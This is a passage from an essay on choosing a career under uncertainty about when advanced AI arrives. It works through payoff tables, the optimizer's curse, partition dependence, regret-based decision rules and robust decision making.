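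Deciding how long to keep exploring is hard. Another of Kidd's commenters tried a rule from a mathematical puzzle about hiring, in which the best strategy is to spend the first 37% of the search only looking. With a median of 15 years until dangerous AI, that gave five or six years of exploring. But the commenter had already worked as a software engineer, and counting those years as exploration left about three. Counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The puzzle also assumes that a person can never go back to an option she has passed over, which is too strict for most jobs. A better reason to stop exploring is that further trials are unlikely to change her choice.

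### Review dates and warning signs

If the student reconsiders her plan only when she feels alarmed, she may do it too often or too late. She can instead choose *review dates*, days on which she will check whether the plan still makes sense. Useful review dates fall shortly before she has to act anyway, such as a month before applications close or, if she is doing a PhD, just before she can leave with a master's.

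She can also write down in advance what would change her mind. A leading company reporting that its research runs almost entirely without human researchers would suggest that advanced AI will come soon. An enforceable agreement to slow development would suggest that it will come later. Other signs concern her own position, such as her employer no longer hiring graduates or her supervisor repeatedly cancelling meetings. For each sign, she should write down how she would change her plan, not just that she would "pay more attention to AI news".

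A forecast that would have stopped her from enrolling may not be enough reason to leave. Suppose the late switch from work earns 45, so she should start work if the chance of early arrival is above 71%. Now suppose she has already enrolled. If she leaves at once, she gets 4 if AI comes soon but only 20 if it comes later, because she will struggle to get back in. If she stays until a reliable signal comes, she gets 3 if AI comes soon and 50 if it comes later. She should leave at once only if the chance of early arrival is above 97%. At 80%, she should take the job if she hasn't enrolled and stay if she has.

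Economists call a similar pattern *hysteresis*, an effect that persists after its cause has disappeared. Pindyck's example is foreign companies' sales in the United States, which rose with the dollar and stayed high after it fell. Hysteresis protects the student from switching plans whenever forecasts move back and forth, as Kokotajlo's have. It can also become an excuse for never leaving, so she should settle on the threshold before she enrolls.

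### Being ready without holding back

Someone might save her effort in case a clear warning comes shortly before advanced AI does. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) studies this question for a funder who wants AGI to go well. In one version of the model, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" exactly when AGI will arrive. By the model's measure, an alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months made the outcome 36% better than having no alarm, and one that let it spend 20% over a year made the outcome 56% better.

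The funder's best plan was to spend more before the alarm than it would have without one, rather than hold money back. This result depends on guesses about inputs such as how quickly extra spending loses its effect. Money is easier to redirect than a person, who can't get two years of policy experience in the six months after an alarm. Holding back therefore looks even worse for the student, since most of what she could contribute in an emergency would come from work she had already done.

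Some people in AI policy give similar advice for a different reason. They expect a person to achieve most of what she does in her career during a few brief periods when governments suddenly have to act. Their example is March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced governments to make policy within weeks. Some of the people who mattered then had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. People who hold this view therefore recommend doing useful long-term work now, keeping up contacts, staying flexible enough to drop that work at short notice, and rethinking the plan every few months.

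People remember those who were in the right place in March 2020, but not those who stayed ready for an opening that never came, so this strategy may look better than it is. Staying ready has a drawback if it means turning down every commitment longer than a year. It also doesn't clearly favor either of the student's options. In the policy job she would hear about an opening sooner, but her employer might not release her to work on it. On the master's course she could take a leave of absence, but fewer officials would know her name. Several months of savings would help in either case, because she could accept a temporary post without first working out how to pay the rent.

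## How can a table mislead when its arithmetic is right?

A student can update her table on every review date, do each sum correctly, and still choose the wrong career because of mistakes in what she put into the cells. Some are bad guesses about the future. Others come from habits that are harder to notice, such as trusting the largest number in the table or checking the figures only when she dislikes the answer.

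### One guess can carry the whole result

In the two-by-two example at even odds, studying first is worth 25, all of it from the payoff of 50 if AI comes later. The table below shows how much each payoff would have to change to produce a tie if the other three stayed the same.

| Cell | Payoff | Payoff that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, AI soon | 5 | 48 |
| Start now, AI later | 2 | 45 |
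| Study first, AI soon | 0 | −43 |
| Study first, AI later | 50 | 7 |

The 50 is also the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on what someone will achieve many years from now in a job she hasn't chosen yet. It would have to be about seven times too high to change the answer, but smaller errors can multiply to that, because a payoff like this is usually the product of several guesses. Suppose the student reaches 50 by assuming a one in two chance of getting a job where she can help the field grow, 20 people she then brings into it, and 5 units of impact from each of them. If each guess is double the true value, the payoff is 0.25 × 10 × 2.5 = 6.25, and she should start now. Independent errors would often cancel out, but someone who is optimistic about her career will probably guess too high on all three.

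She should therefore spend most of her time on this cell and very little on the cell containing the 2. Breaking the payoff into parts helps, because she can ask people who took the same path how many newcomers they brought in. When two options are close, as in Levin's comparison of a master's with a job, almost any cell can change the answer.

### The highest estimate is probably too high

Suppose the student's three options are equally good. Her estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units. The option with the highest estimate is probably one she has overrated. On average, she will overrate it by 0.85 standard deviations, or about 4.2 units.

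Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased. Real differences between the options reduce the problem. Based on the figures in their 2007 correction, if the three options were spaced 5 units apart, she would overrate her choice by 2.7 units on average and pick the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of 10 units, she would overrate it by about 1 unit on average and pick the best option 92% of the time.

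Comparing more options makes the overestimate larger. With 30 equally good options, it is around twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. She can still consider many careers, since a longer list may contain a better one, but she should expect the top-scoring one to be less good than its score suggests.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. If every option is equally uncertain, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much less certain than others, because a very uncertain option is more likely to look much better than it is.

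In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 imaginary charities. Their true effectiveness all came from the same distribution, but half were speculative, with errors in their estimates four times as large as the others'. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Someone who ignored the speculative charities and chose the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as someone who chose the highest estimate overall.

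A table of careers has the same problem. The student can find out roughly what an entry-level policy job involves, but the payoff for a research career in the late 2030s could be almost anything. If she compares several distant careers with a few familiar jobs, one of the distant careers will probably come first even if none of them is better than the familiar jobs.

### How far should the 50 shrink?

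Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what she would have expected before making the estimate. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = *a* × estimate + (1 − *a*) × prior mean,

where *a* = 1/(1 + (error/spread)²). The error is the standard deviation of her mistakes, and the spread is how much options of this kind really differ from one another.

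Suppose she thinks her 50 could easily be wrong by 25, and that careers like this one usually have payoffs of around 5, with a spread of 5. Then *a* is 1/26, and the corrected payoff is 5 + 45/26, or about 6.7. This is just below the 7 required to favor studying first at even odds. If she also corrects the other three cells, with an error of 1 for each, starting now is still slightly ahead, at 3.56 to 3.46.

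But the correction also depends on guesses. If the spread is 5.4 instead of 5, the corrected payoff reaches 7 and the options tie. If the spread is 10, the corrected payoff is about 11 and studying first comes out ahead. titotal calls this a kind of trap, since correcting for uncertain numbers requires more uncertain numbers.

Assuming a bell curve matters even more. Under a bell-curve prior with a mean of 5 and a spread of 5, a true payoff of 50 is practically impossible, so the formula attributes nearly all of her estimate to error. If careers occasionally turn out ten times better than usual, the prior should have a *heavy tail*, which assigns extreme values a realistic probability.

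*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) illustrates the difference with the baseball player Roberto Clemente. In 1970, Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 attempts, while the average for a group of 18 players was 26.5%. A standard correction predicted 29% for the rest of his season, and he finished with 34.6%. The correction improved the predictions for the group overall but did badly for its most exceptional member, because it used a bell-curve prior, which moves every player's estimate the same fraction of the way to the average. A heavy-tailed prior moves the estimates for ordinary players about as much and those for exceptional players less.

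When I replaced the bell curve in the student's example with a heavy-tailed prior (a Cauchy distribution) that has the same centre and middle half, the 50 fell to about 13, so studying first wins again. She could therefore reach either answer, depending on how common she thinks exceptional careers are.

The evidence on how much people differ in output and impact is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that the top 10% of workers in many regular jobs produce only about a quarter of the output. Among founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, around 1% hold 80% of the equity. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* disputes the common view in effective altruism that differences in impact are this large.

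Careers also differ less in expected value than in past results. A few lottery tickets win huge prizes, but all tickets are worth the same before the draw. The payoff in a cell is already an average over good and bad luck, so the prior should reflect only differences that someone could have predicted. 80,000 Hours guesses that these predictable differences are still large in some fields, and finds the clearest evidence in science, where early performance predicts later publications.

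So a student with a strong research record has some reason to shrink her estimate less, but a feeling that a career could be enormous is not such a reason. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019), about online experiments, suggests that with heavy tails, very large measured effects need almost no discount. But those effects come from experiments on real users, and even Clemente had 45 attempts, whereas the 50 was not based on any measurement.

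The charity evaluator GiveWell uses a cruder discount. According to titotal, it multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. The same multiplier would reduce the 50 to 6.5. *The best cause will disappoint you*, in the copy on the EA Forum, describes "cluster thinking", which limits how much weight any one argument can have. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another then gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. The student could treat her table as one such argument, alongside advice from people in the field and her own experience. This would protect her from a wild guess, but she would lose information if the large number was right.

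### The columns can change the probabilities

How the student divides up the future can affect how likely she thinks each part is. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split across whatever categories they see, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start by giving each category the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know.

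In one of these experiments, members of a society for decision analysts estimated how many members it would have in five years. One group had a single category for "more than 1,000", and the median probability was 12%. The other group had four categories above 1,000, and their probabilities for these added up to 27%. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) also describes a test in which business students predicted two stock indexes. For the Jakarta index, which they knew almost nothing about, the probability they gave to a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one of four categories and 75% when it was split into three of the four. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the probability rose from 25% to 50%.

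A large replication suggests that the effect is real but weaker than early studies indicated. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four related studies with 603 Americans, changing the wording of a question to suggest different categories. The probabilities people gave mostly moved as expected. In the one study where people made a choice instead of stating a probability, the wording had no consistent effect. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts eleven effect sizes in the replication, with seven smaller than in the original and two indistinguishable from zero.

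For most students, AI arrival dates are probably closer in familiarity to the Jakarta index than to the NASDAQ. Suppose a student, before seeing any columns, would give AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2032. An even split across the columns would put that chance at 50% if the table had one column before 2032 and one after, and at 80% if it had four before and one after. If she ends up halfway between her own view and the even split, she will write 45% in the first table and 60% in the second. The difference doesn't matter if her break-even probability is 91%. It would change her decision if the break-even were 50%, as in the case where she could easily return to study but couldn't usefully leave it.

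She can avoid this problem by writing down her probability that advanced AI will arrive by each of several dates before she draws the columns. She can then divide the years into columns, starting a new one wherever the payoffs change. As a check, she can fill in the probabilities again a week later using different columns.

Dividing up an aim has a similar effect. Fox and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt in which business students compared possible future jobs. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it split into two items, the stability of the firm and their own security within it, and gave these 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44. Someone who lists four kinds of influence and one line for income may therefore give influence more weight than she meant to. Keeping a separate table for each aim avoids this.

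### What nobody thought to include

People also give too little probability to whatever they leave off the list. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people estimated how likely each of several causes was to explain a car's failure to start. When the researchers removed some causes from the list, the probability of those causes should all have gone to "all other causes", but people moved only part of it there and spread the rest over the causes still listed.

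A column labelled "anything else" will probably get too little probability for the same reason, and many tables don't have one. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that using a complete set of scenarios means assuming we know every possible outcome before deciding. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set out much of the standard theory of expected utility, called a simplified set of scenarios a "small world". He recognised that nobody could plan a whole life in one table, so people have to work with smaller ones.

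Joyce's test allows a small table if there is good reason to think the full one would give the same answer. The student can apply it to a recession, because she knows what a recession is, but not to something that hasn't occurred to her. Economists call not having thought of a scenario *unawareness*, which differs from thinking of it and judging it unlikely.

She can still estimate how much an omitted scenario might matter. Suppose she sets aside 20% for scenarios she hasn't imagined. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that people who discover a new possibility should keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones, so her even odds become 40% and 40%. In the two-by-two example, starting now would have to beat studying first by 86 in the unknown scenarios to change the answer. If the payoff of 50 were only 10, a gap of 6 would be enough. An omission therefore matters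 most when the result is close or depends on a payoff she already doubts.

A missing option can do more harm than a missing scenario, because she can't choose something that isn't in the table. She could look for both by imagining that it is 2032 and the decision has turned out badly, then writing down what happened. She could also ask someone outside AI, who may know of a fellowship or a part-time course that never comes up on AI forums.

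### Early AI and late AI may reward different skills

The reasons AI arrives early or late affect which skills are useful, so the arrival date changes more than the number of years left for the same work. An early arrival probably means methods much like today's, as Lawsen noted, but researchers may have replaced those methods before a late arrival.

The formula for useful years assumes that a degree has the same benefit whenever AI arrives, and it can mislead when the benefit depends on the date. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 4 years or in 20, and a degree takes two years. Starting work now gives an average of 12 useful years, while studying first leaves either 2 or 18. The three degrees below all raise yearly output by an average of 30% across the two scenarios.

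| Output after studying, compared with no degree | AI in 4 years | AI in 20 years | Average value of studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benefit whenever AI arrives | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Training in today's AI systems | 1.6 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Broad foundations | 1.0 | 1.6 | 15.4 |

The specialised degree is worse than starting now, because its benefit is largest when she has only two years to use it. The broad degree is easily the best of the three options. Someone who used the average benefit of 30% for both degrees would conclude that they were equally good and slightly better than starting now.

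The "start now" row can change in the same way. If AI is going to surpass experts in three years, it may take over much of a junior programmer's work in the second year, or it may make her several times more productive until the three years are up. Multiplying three years by a normal year's output would be wrong in both cases.

Before filling in a column, the student can write a few sentences about how AI arrived and who is still hiring. If she can think of two plausible stories with very different payoffs, she should split the column. Splitting takes more work and adds more numbers to guess, so it is worth doing only where the best career differs between the two stories.

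### Is work worth nothing after AI arrives?

The freshman's payoff of 0 for studying first assumes that work after an early arrival is worth nothing. Studying first already comes out ahead, and a higher payoff would only increase its lead, so the assumption doesn't affect the answer there, but it determines the result in many other calculations.

One example is the 200% boost the student needs from a two-year master's if AI is three years away. Suppose instead that she would work 30 years in total, each year after AI arrives is worth some fraction of a year before it, and the degree keeps raising her output by the same percentage.

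| Value of a year's work after arrival | Boost the master's needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200% |
| 5% of a year before arrival | 85% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 100% | 7% |

If a year of work after arrival is worth even a tenth as much as a year before it, the required boost falls by almost three quarters. There are 27 years after arrival and only three before, so even a small value for each later year adds up.

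If the degree makes no difference after advanced AI arrives, the later years cancel out, as with income, and the required boost is still 200%. A degree in public policy might continue to help if governments spend the following decade writing new rules, but it might not if officials get all their analysis from AI.

The same assumption affects projects like Ord's book. At the high end of the extended November forecasts, the book had to be 5.7 times as valuable as the alternative. If it would keep 30% of its value after advanced AI arrives, it only has to be 2.4 times as valuable.

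Valuing the years after arrival at zero is reasonable if arrival means that AI takes control from humanity, but much less so if it means only that technological progress has doubled in speed. For some policy work, the years after arrival could be worth more than the years before. Since a single definition of arrival can cover all these cases, the student should run the calculation with several values and see whether her choice changes. If it does, the definition of arrival probably matters more than the date.

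### Changing the numbers until they agree

People who already know what they want can usually find numbers that support it. The student may see a result in favour of the job, feel that something is wrong, and decide that 20 was too low for the master's. If the first result had favoured the master's, she might never have reconsidered the 20.

This has the same effect as the optimizer's curse, except that she is choosing among versions of one number. Suppose the true payoff for studying if AI comes later is 5, and she honestly estimates it three times, with independent errors of 25. If she keeps the highest estimate, she will overrate the payoff by about 21 on average and write 26. At even odds, studying first then appears to be worth 13 instead of its true 2.5, so it looks better than starting now, which is worth 3.5.

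Several people cited in earlier sections reached conclusions that match their own choices. The freshman favoured staying at university, Gleave recommends the kind of degree he finished, the critic of PhDs left one, and Levin, who has an unfinished master's, ended with a calculation that favours the job. This is weak evidence of bias, because experience can give people good reasons for their views as well as a motive to defend them. But a student who uses a payoff estimate from one of them should also ask someone who made the opposite choice.

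Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who reviewed the biases that affect decision analyses, distinguish errors in thinking from errors caused by wanting a particular result, and consider both hard to correct. More careful arithmetic doesn't correct the second kind. The student can write down all her payoffs before multiplying anything and keep that first version. Each time she changes a number, she can ask whether she would have accepted the reason for the change if it had hurt her preferred option. A friend who doesn't know which option she prefers could also fill in a copy.

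Her discomfort with a result may still be a sign that the table leaves something out. If the table favours a job in another city and she feels dismayed, she may have forgotten to include living far from her partner, which she should then add as a separate consideration. If she instead raised the 50 until the dismay went away, she would get the answer she wants for a reason that isn't true.

### Do structured methods improve decisions?

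No trial seems to have compared people who chose a career using a table of AI arrival dates with people who chose without one. Such a trial would take many years, and advanced AI might arrive before it finished.

The best evidence on structured decisions comes from medicine. In randomised trials, patients who received leaflets or videos explaining their options and the likely results knew more about the choice and judged the risks more accurately. They were also more likely to choose a treatment that fitted what they said they cared about. A career table might likewise help the student compare her options with her aims, but doctors can usually take their figures from studies of earlier patients, and she has no such studies to use.

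Research on prediction has the same limitation. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s, many studies have found that simple formulas predict outcomes such as academic success at least as well as experts do. Researchers usually build these formulas from cases where they know what happened.

Itamar Gati and colleagues contacted people six years after they had used a computer program that compared occupations with their preferences. Those working in an occupation the program had recommended were more often highly satisfied with their occupation than the others were. The program may have helped, but people with clear and realistic preferences might have received better recommendations and been happier anyway. A person's satisfaction is also easier to judge after six years than their influence on how the world handles AI.

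A table is therefore most likely to help with steps that don't need a forecast of the distant future, such as listing more options and checking them against her aims. She can also test some of her nearer-term guesses. For example, she can write down what she expects to achieve in a year in the policy job, and how much of that she expects to be due to her own work. She can then compare this with what happens and adjust the payoffs she hasn't been able to test.

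## Which rule should decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Suppose the student has tested every guess she can and still doesn't know how likely early arrival is. The highest forecast in her notes, extended to five years, is 82.5%. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress before, so she can't rule out 95%, but she can't rule out 50% either. In the two-by-two example, studying first has the higher expected value unless the probability of early arrival is above 91%, in which case starting now does. Her range extends to both sides of 91%, so expected value can't settle the choice until she picks a probability.

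Other rules need only a range of probabilities, or none at all, but they lead to different choices even for a table with four numbers.

### What makes uncertainty deep

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) is a report for the research organisation RAND on decisions whose effects last for decades. It defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how to model the future, what probabilities to use in the model, or how to value the outcomes.

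The student may face all of these problems at once. She doesn't know whether AI will replace junior policy staff or make them more useful, which is a question about the model. Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. She may be unsure how much she values influence over AI policy compared with a quiet life. A perfect forecast of the arrival date would solve only the second problem.

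Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) collected methods for making decisions when probabilities cannot be trusted in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*. They think decision-makers have had good reason to lose confidence in their ability to predict technological, economic and social change. In the book's chapter *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) adds that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast.

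Ord uses the phrase more loosely. In the Forethought essay, he calls AI timelines deeply uncertain but still gives a full, though very wide, probability distribution. Anyone who accepts it can calculate an expected value. Under RAND's definition, people may have no distribution they can accept.

### Does everyone have a probability?

Savage treated a probability as a measure of personal confidence. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) illustrates this with a baseball fan who is asked in April whether the Yankees will win the World Series and gives them a 25% chance. No season is quite like another, so the fan can't read the number off past results, but it still expresses how sure the fan is. In the same way, the student could give a probability for the arrival of advanced AI. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome recommends continuing to use expected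 value: "do your best with probabilities and values".

The student has to choose even if she won't estimate how likely early arrival is. If she enrols to get the highest expected payoff, she is acting as if that probability were below 91%.

Other philosophers think the evidence is sometimes too thin for a single number. Joyce, who proposed the test for small tables, argues that when the data are incomplete or ambiguous, a person's opinions should be imprecise too. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain in *Tough enough?* that such a person has a set of probabilities, which philosophers sometimes picture as a committee. On the student's committee, one member would be sure that the right probability is 50%, another would be sure that it is 95%, and there would be others at every value in between.

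A famous example from Daniel Ellsberg shows how tempting it is to avoid unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. When drawing a red ball wins a prize, most people choose the first urn. They also choose it when a black ball wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices. Savage's followers regard this pattern as a common mistake, while defenders of imprecise probabilities see it as sensible caution.

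If the student compromises by giving each committee member a weight, she ends up with a single probability again, as Savage objected. For example, if she thinks every value from 50% to 95% is equally likely to be right, the average is 72.5%, and studying first wins because it scores 13.75 against about 4.2. So if she believes she has no single probability, she can't say how likely each committee member is to be right either.

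This dispute doesn't affect her choice if her whole range of probabilities lies on one side of the break-even value. The published forecasts all fell below it, so she needs another rule only because she extended the range to 95%.

### Rules that use no probabilities

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst payoff is 2 for starting now and 0 for studying first, so maximin favours starting now. The choice depends only on these two numbers, so it would stay the same if studying first had a payoff of 5,000 in the "later" column, or if the chance of early arrival were one in a million. If the student could leave the degree for a job with a payoff of 3, studying first would have the better worst case.

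Maximin is easier to defend when the worst case is something a person couldn't bear, such as being unable to pay the rent. Even then, the logarithmic utility used earlier for income makes very low pay weigh heavily in her decision without ignoring how likely it is.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed considering the best case too. A person gives an option's best payoff a weight of α and its worst payoff a weight of 1 − α. Starting now scores 5α + 2(1 − α), and studying first scores 50α. They tie when α is 2/47, or about 4%, so anyone who chooses a higher α, even a pessimist, should study first. But it is hard to say what α measures. It can't be the probability of a scenario, because starting now has its best payoff if AI comes soon, while studying first has its best payoff if AI comes later.

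*Minimax regret*, which Savage described, means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that scenario.

| | Regret if AI comes soon | Regret if AI comes later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Study first | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Studying first is easily the best option under this rule. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage meant it as a rule of thumb for people who have only a vague idea of the probabilities but are sure that, for some options, even the largest loss would be acceptably small. A loss of 5 seems small enough.

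With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret always picks the same option as expected value at even odds, because both rules compare the same two losses, here 5 and 48. So someone who uses minimax regret because she has no idea how likely early arrival is will act as if the chance were one half. If she keeps using it, she will still do this even after becoming 99% sure that AI will arrive early.

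The answer also depends on how she measures regret. Lempert and colleagues describe a relative version, which divides each regret by the best payoff in its scenario, on the reasoning that missing out on $100 matters more if the best available result was $200 than if it was $1 million. If AI comes soon, studying first loses all of the available 5, a relative regret of 100%. If AI comes later, starting now loses 48 of the available 50, or 96%, so starting now has the smaller maximum relative regret.

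Dividing one column by 5 and the other by 50 has the same effect as giving work in the early scenario ten times the leverage. If the student believes the leverage is that large, she should include it explicitly in her payoffs rather than introduce it through her choice of formula.

### When a rejected option changes the choice

Suppose the student now hears of a temporary post on an emergency project, which would be worth 50 if AI comes soon and nothing if it comes later.

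| | AI soon | AI later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5 | 2 | 48 |
| Study first | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Emergency project | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The best payoff in the "soon" column has risen from 5 to 50, so the regret for studying in that column has also risen to 50. Hearing about the project has therefore switched the minimax regret choice from studying to starting now, even though she isn't going to take the project and it doesn't change what either option would achieve.

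She passes up the chance of 50 just as much by starting now as by studying, so that loss is no reason to switch, even if, as a defender could say, the larger regret correctly records it. Starting now is also a strange choice because it pays only 5 or 2, while tossing a coin between studying and the project would give her an expected payoff of 25 in either scenario. No probability of early arrival would make starting now the best of the three in expected value.

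Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a new candidate enters, loses, and changes which of the others wins. They consider it a strong reason to avoid rules based on regret. It is also a practical problem for career tables. Looking for more options is usually good advice, but under minimax regret each long shot she adds could reverse her choice between the options she already had.

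### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Each of the student's two options is best somewhere in her range of 50% to 95%. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a permissive rule that allows any option with the highest expected value at some probability in the range, so she may do either. A stricter rule allows only an option that is best at every probability in the range, so she may do neither. Mogensen and Thorstad object to both rules because a single probability can override all the others. Starting now, for example, is best in only about the top tenth of her range, but that is enough for the first rule to allow it and for the second to forbid the other option.

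A more decisive rule is to choose the option with the higher worst expected value. Starting now does worst at 50%, where it is worth 3.5, and studying first does worst at 95%, where it is worth 2.5, so the student should start now. But if the top of her range were 92%, studying first would be worth at least 4, and she should study. If it were 93%, the two options would tie. She adopted a range because she couldn't defend a single number, but her choice now depends on whether the range ends at 92% or 95%, which is probably even harder to defend.

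Caution of this kind can also make her turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a friend offers her a bet that wins 10 if AI comes soon and loses 11 if it comes later. At a 50% chance of AI coming soon, she would expect to lose half a unit, so she refuses. The friend then offers a bet that wins 12 if AI comes later and loses 9 if it comes soon. At a 95% chance of AI coming soon, she would expect to lose almost 8, so she refuses that too. Together the bets would have won her 1 whatever happened. She would accept them if they were offered together, but jobs and courses rarely are.

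The range is more useful as a prompt to look for a better option. Suppose the student could take the policy job and do the master's part-time. This mixed path scores 3 if AI comes soon and 25 if it comes later.

| | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Worst expected value, 50–95% | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 2 | 48 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Study first | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |
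| Mixed path | 3 | 25 | 4.1 | 14 |

The mixed path has the best worst payoff and the best worst expected value. Its expected value is 1.6 higher than that of studying first if the true probability is 95%, but 11 lower if it is 50%. It has the highest expected value of the three paths only when the probability is between about 89% and 92%. On these payoffs, the student would have to be very worried about the top of her range to choose it. She could check whether the payoff of 25 is realistic by asking people who took the course part-time how much they learned.

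### Is it a mistake to minimise regret?

Ord thinks people worry too much about regret. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among fourteen common mistakes about timelines. People imagine feeling like a "chump" if they spend years on a project and AI then makes it obsolete, but Ord points out that this doesn't make the decision wrong in expectation. Ord accepts the same risk with a book, despite the 1 in 5 chance of "kicking myself".

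Ord is describing a feeling of regret, which differs from Savage's measure, and in the two-by-two example the two favour opposite choices. People who studied and then saw AI arrive feel regret most easily, so dreading it pushes people towards starting now. Minimax regret favours studying because it also counts the 48 units that a person loses by starting too soon. She may never feel that loss, since she won't see how her career would have gone if she had studied first.

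Ord's objection still applies to the formal rule, minimax regret. Even if early arrival is 97% likely, which makes starting now worth 4.9 and studying first worth 1.5, the rule favours studying first. Someone whose only aim is to reduce the risks from AI has no reason to accept that result.

The best reply is that the student has one career and will have to live with how it turns out. If satisfaction is one of her aims, years of feeling foolish make an outcome worse, and a table that leaves them out is incomplete. She may also be more likely to give up halfway through a plan she fears she will regret. Lempert and colleagues similarly write that officials want to avoid strategies that will look foolish in retrospect.

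She can allow for this without adopting minimax regret if she subtracts the feeling from the payoff of any outcome in which she would have it. Suppose Ord's book is worth three times the alternative. After the 20% delay discount, its expected value is 2.4, compared with 1. A 1 in 5 chance of regret would cancel that advantage only if the regret were as bad as losing 7 units, more than twice what the book could achieve. In the two-by-two example at 82.5%, a regret as bad as losing a little over 5 units would favour starting now. So the feeling can reasonably decide a fairly close choice, but it would have to be extreme to stop Ord writing the book.

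A community can ignore regret over risks that affect one student at a time, such as a poor supervisor, because its members' good and bad luck will average out. Luck about the arrival date won't average out, because if AI comes soon, it comes soon for everyone who enrolled. A community can protect itself against that risk only by having some of its members prepare for each date, as Ord recommends.

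### Testing a plan against many futures

RAND's method, *robust decision making*, focuses less on choosing a rule than on finding out when a strategy fails. A strategy is *robust* if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios by computer, work out how each strategy would do in each one, and look for those where a promising strategy does badly. They then try to improve the strategy and test it again.

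Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and the technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned from using it. That result showed policymakers which facts about the economy to investigate.

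The student can do something similar in a spreadsheet. Suppose she tries three chances of early arrival (30%, 50% and 80%), three levels of leverage for early work (1, 3 and 10) and three payoffs for studying if AI comes later (10, 25 and 50), which makes 27 combinations. For each pairing of chance and leverage, the table shows how many of the three payoffs make starting now the better choice.

| Leverage of early work | 30% chance of early arrival | 50% | 80% |
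|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Studying first wins in eight of the nine cases if leverage is 1, but starting now wins in seven of the nine if leverage is 10. If the chance of early arrival is 80%, starting now wins with a leverage of at least 3, whichever late payoff she uses. She should therefore find out more about leverage before doing more work on the payoff of 50.

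Starting now wins in 12 of the 27 cases, but that doesn't mean it has a 44% chance of being right. If she had tried leverages of 1, 1.5 and 3 instead, it would have won in only 7. Lempert and colleagues recognise that people still have to judge which scenarios and values matter most. They advise including doubtful scenarios, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including a doubtful one. Even a very large set will miss futures that nobody has thought of.

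Their main worked example concerned economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy was robust in it, so they turned to strategies that change as new information arrives. A student follows the same idea if she enrols with a set date for reconsidering and a job she could move to.

### Settling for good enough

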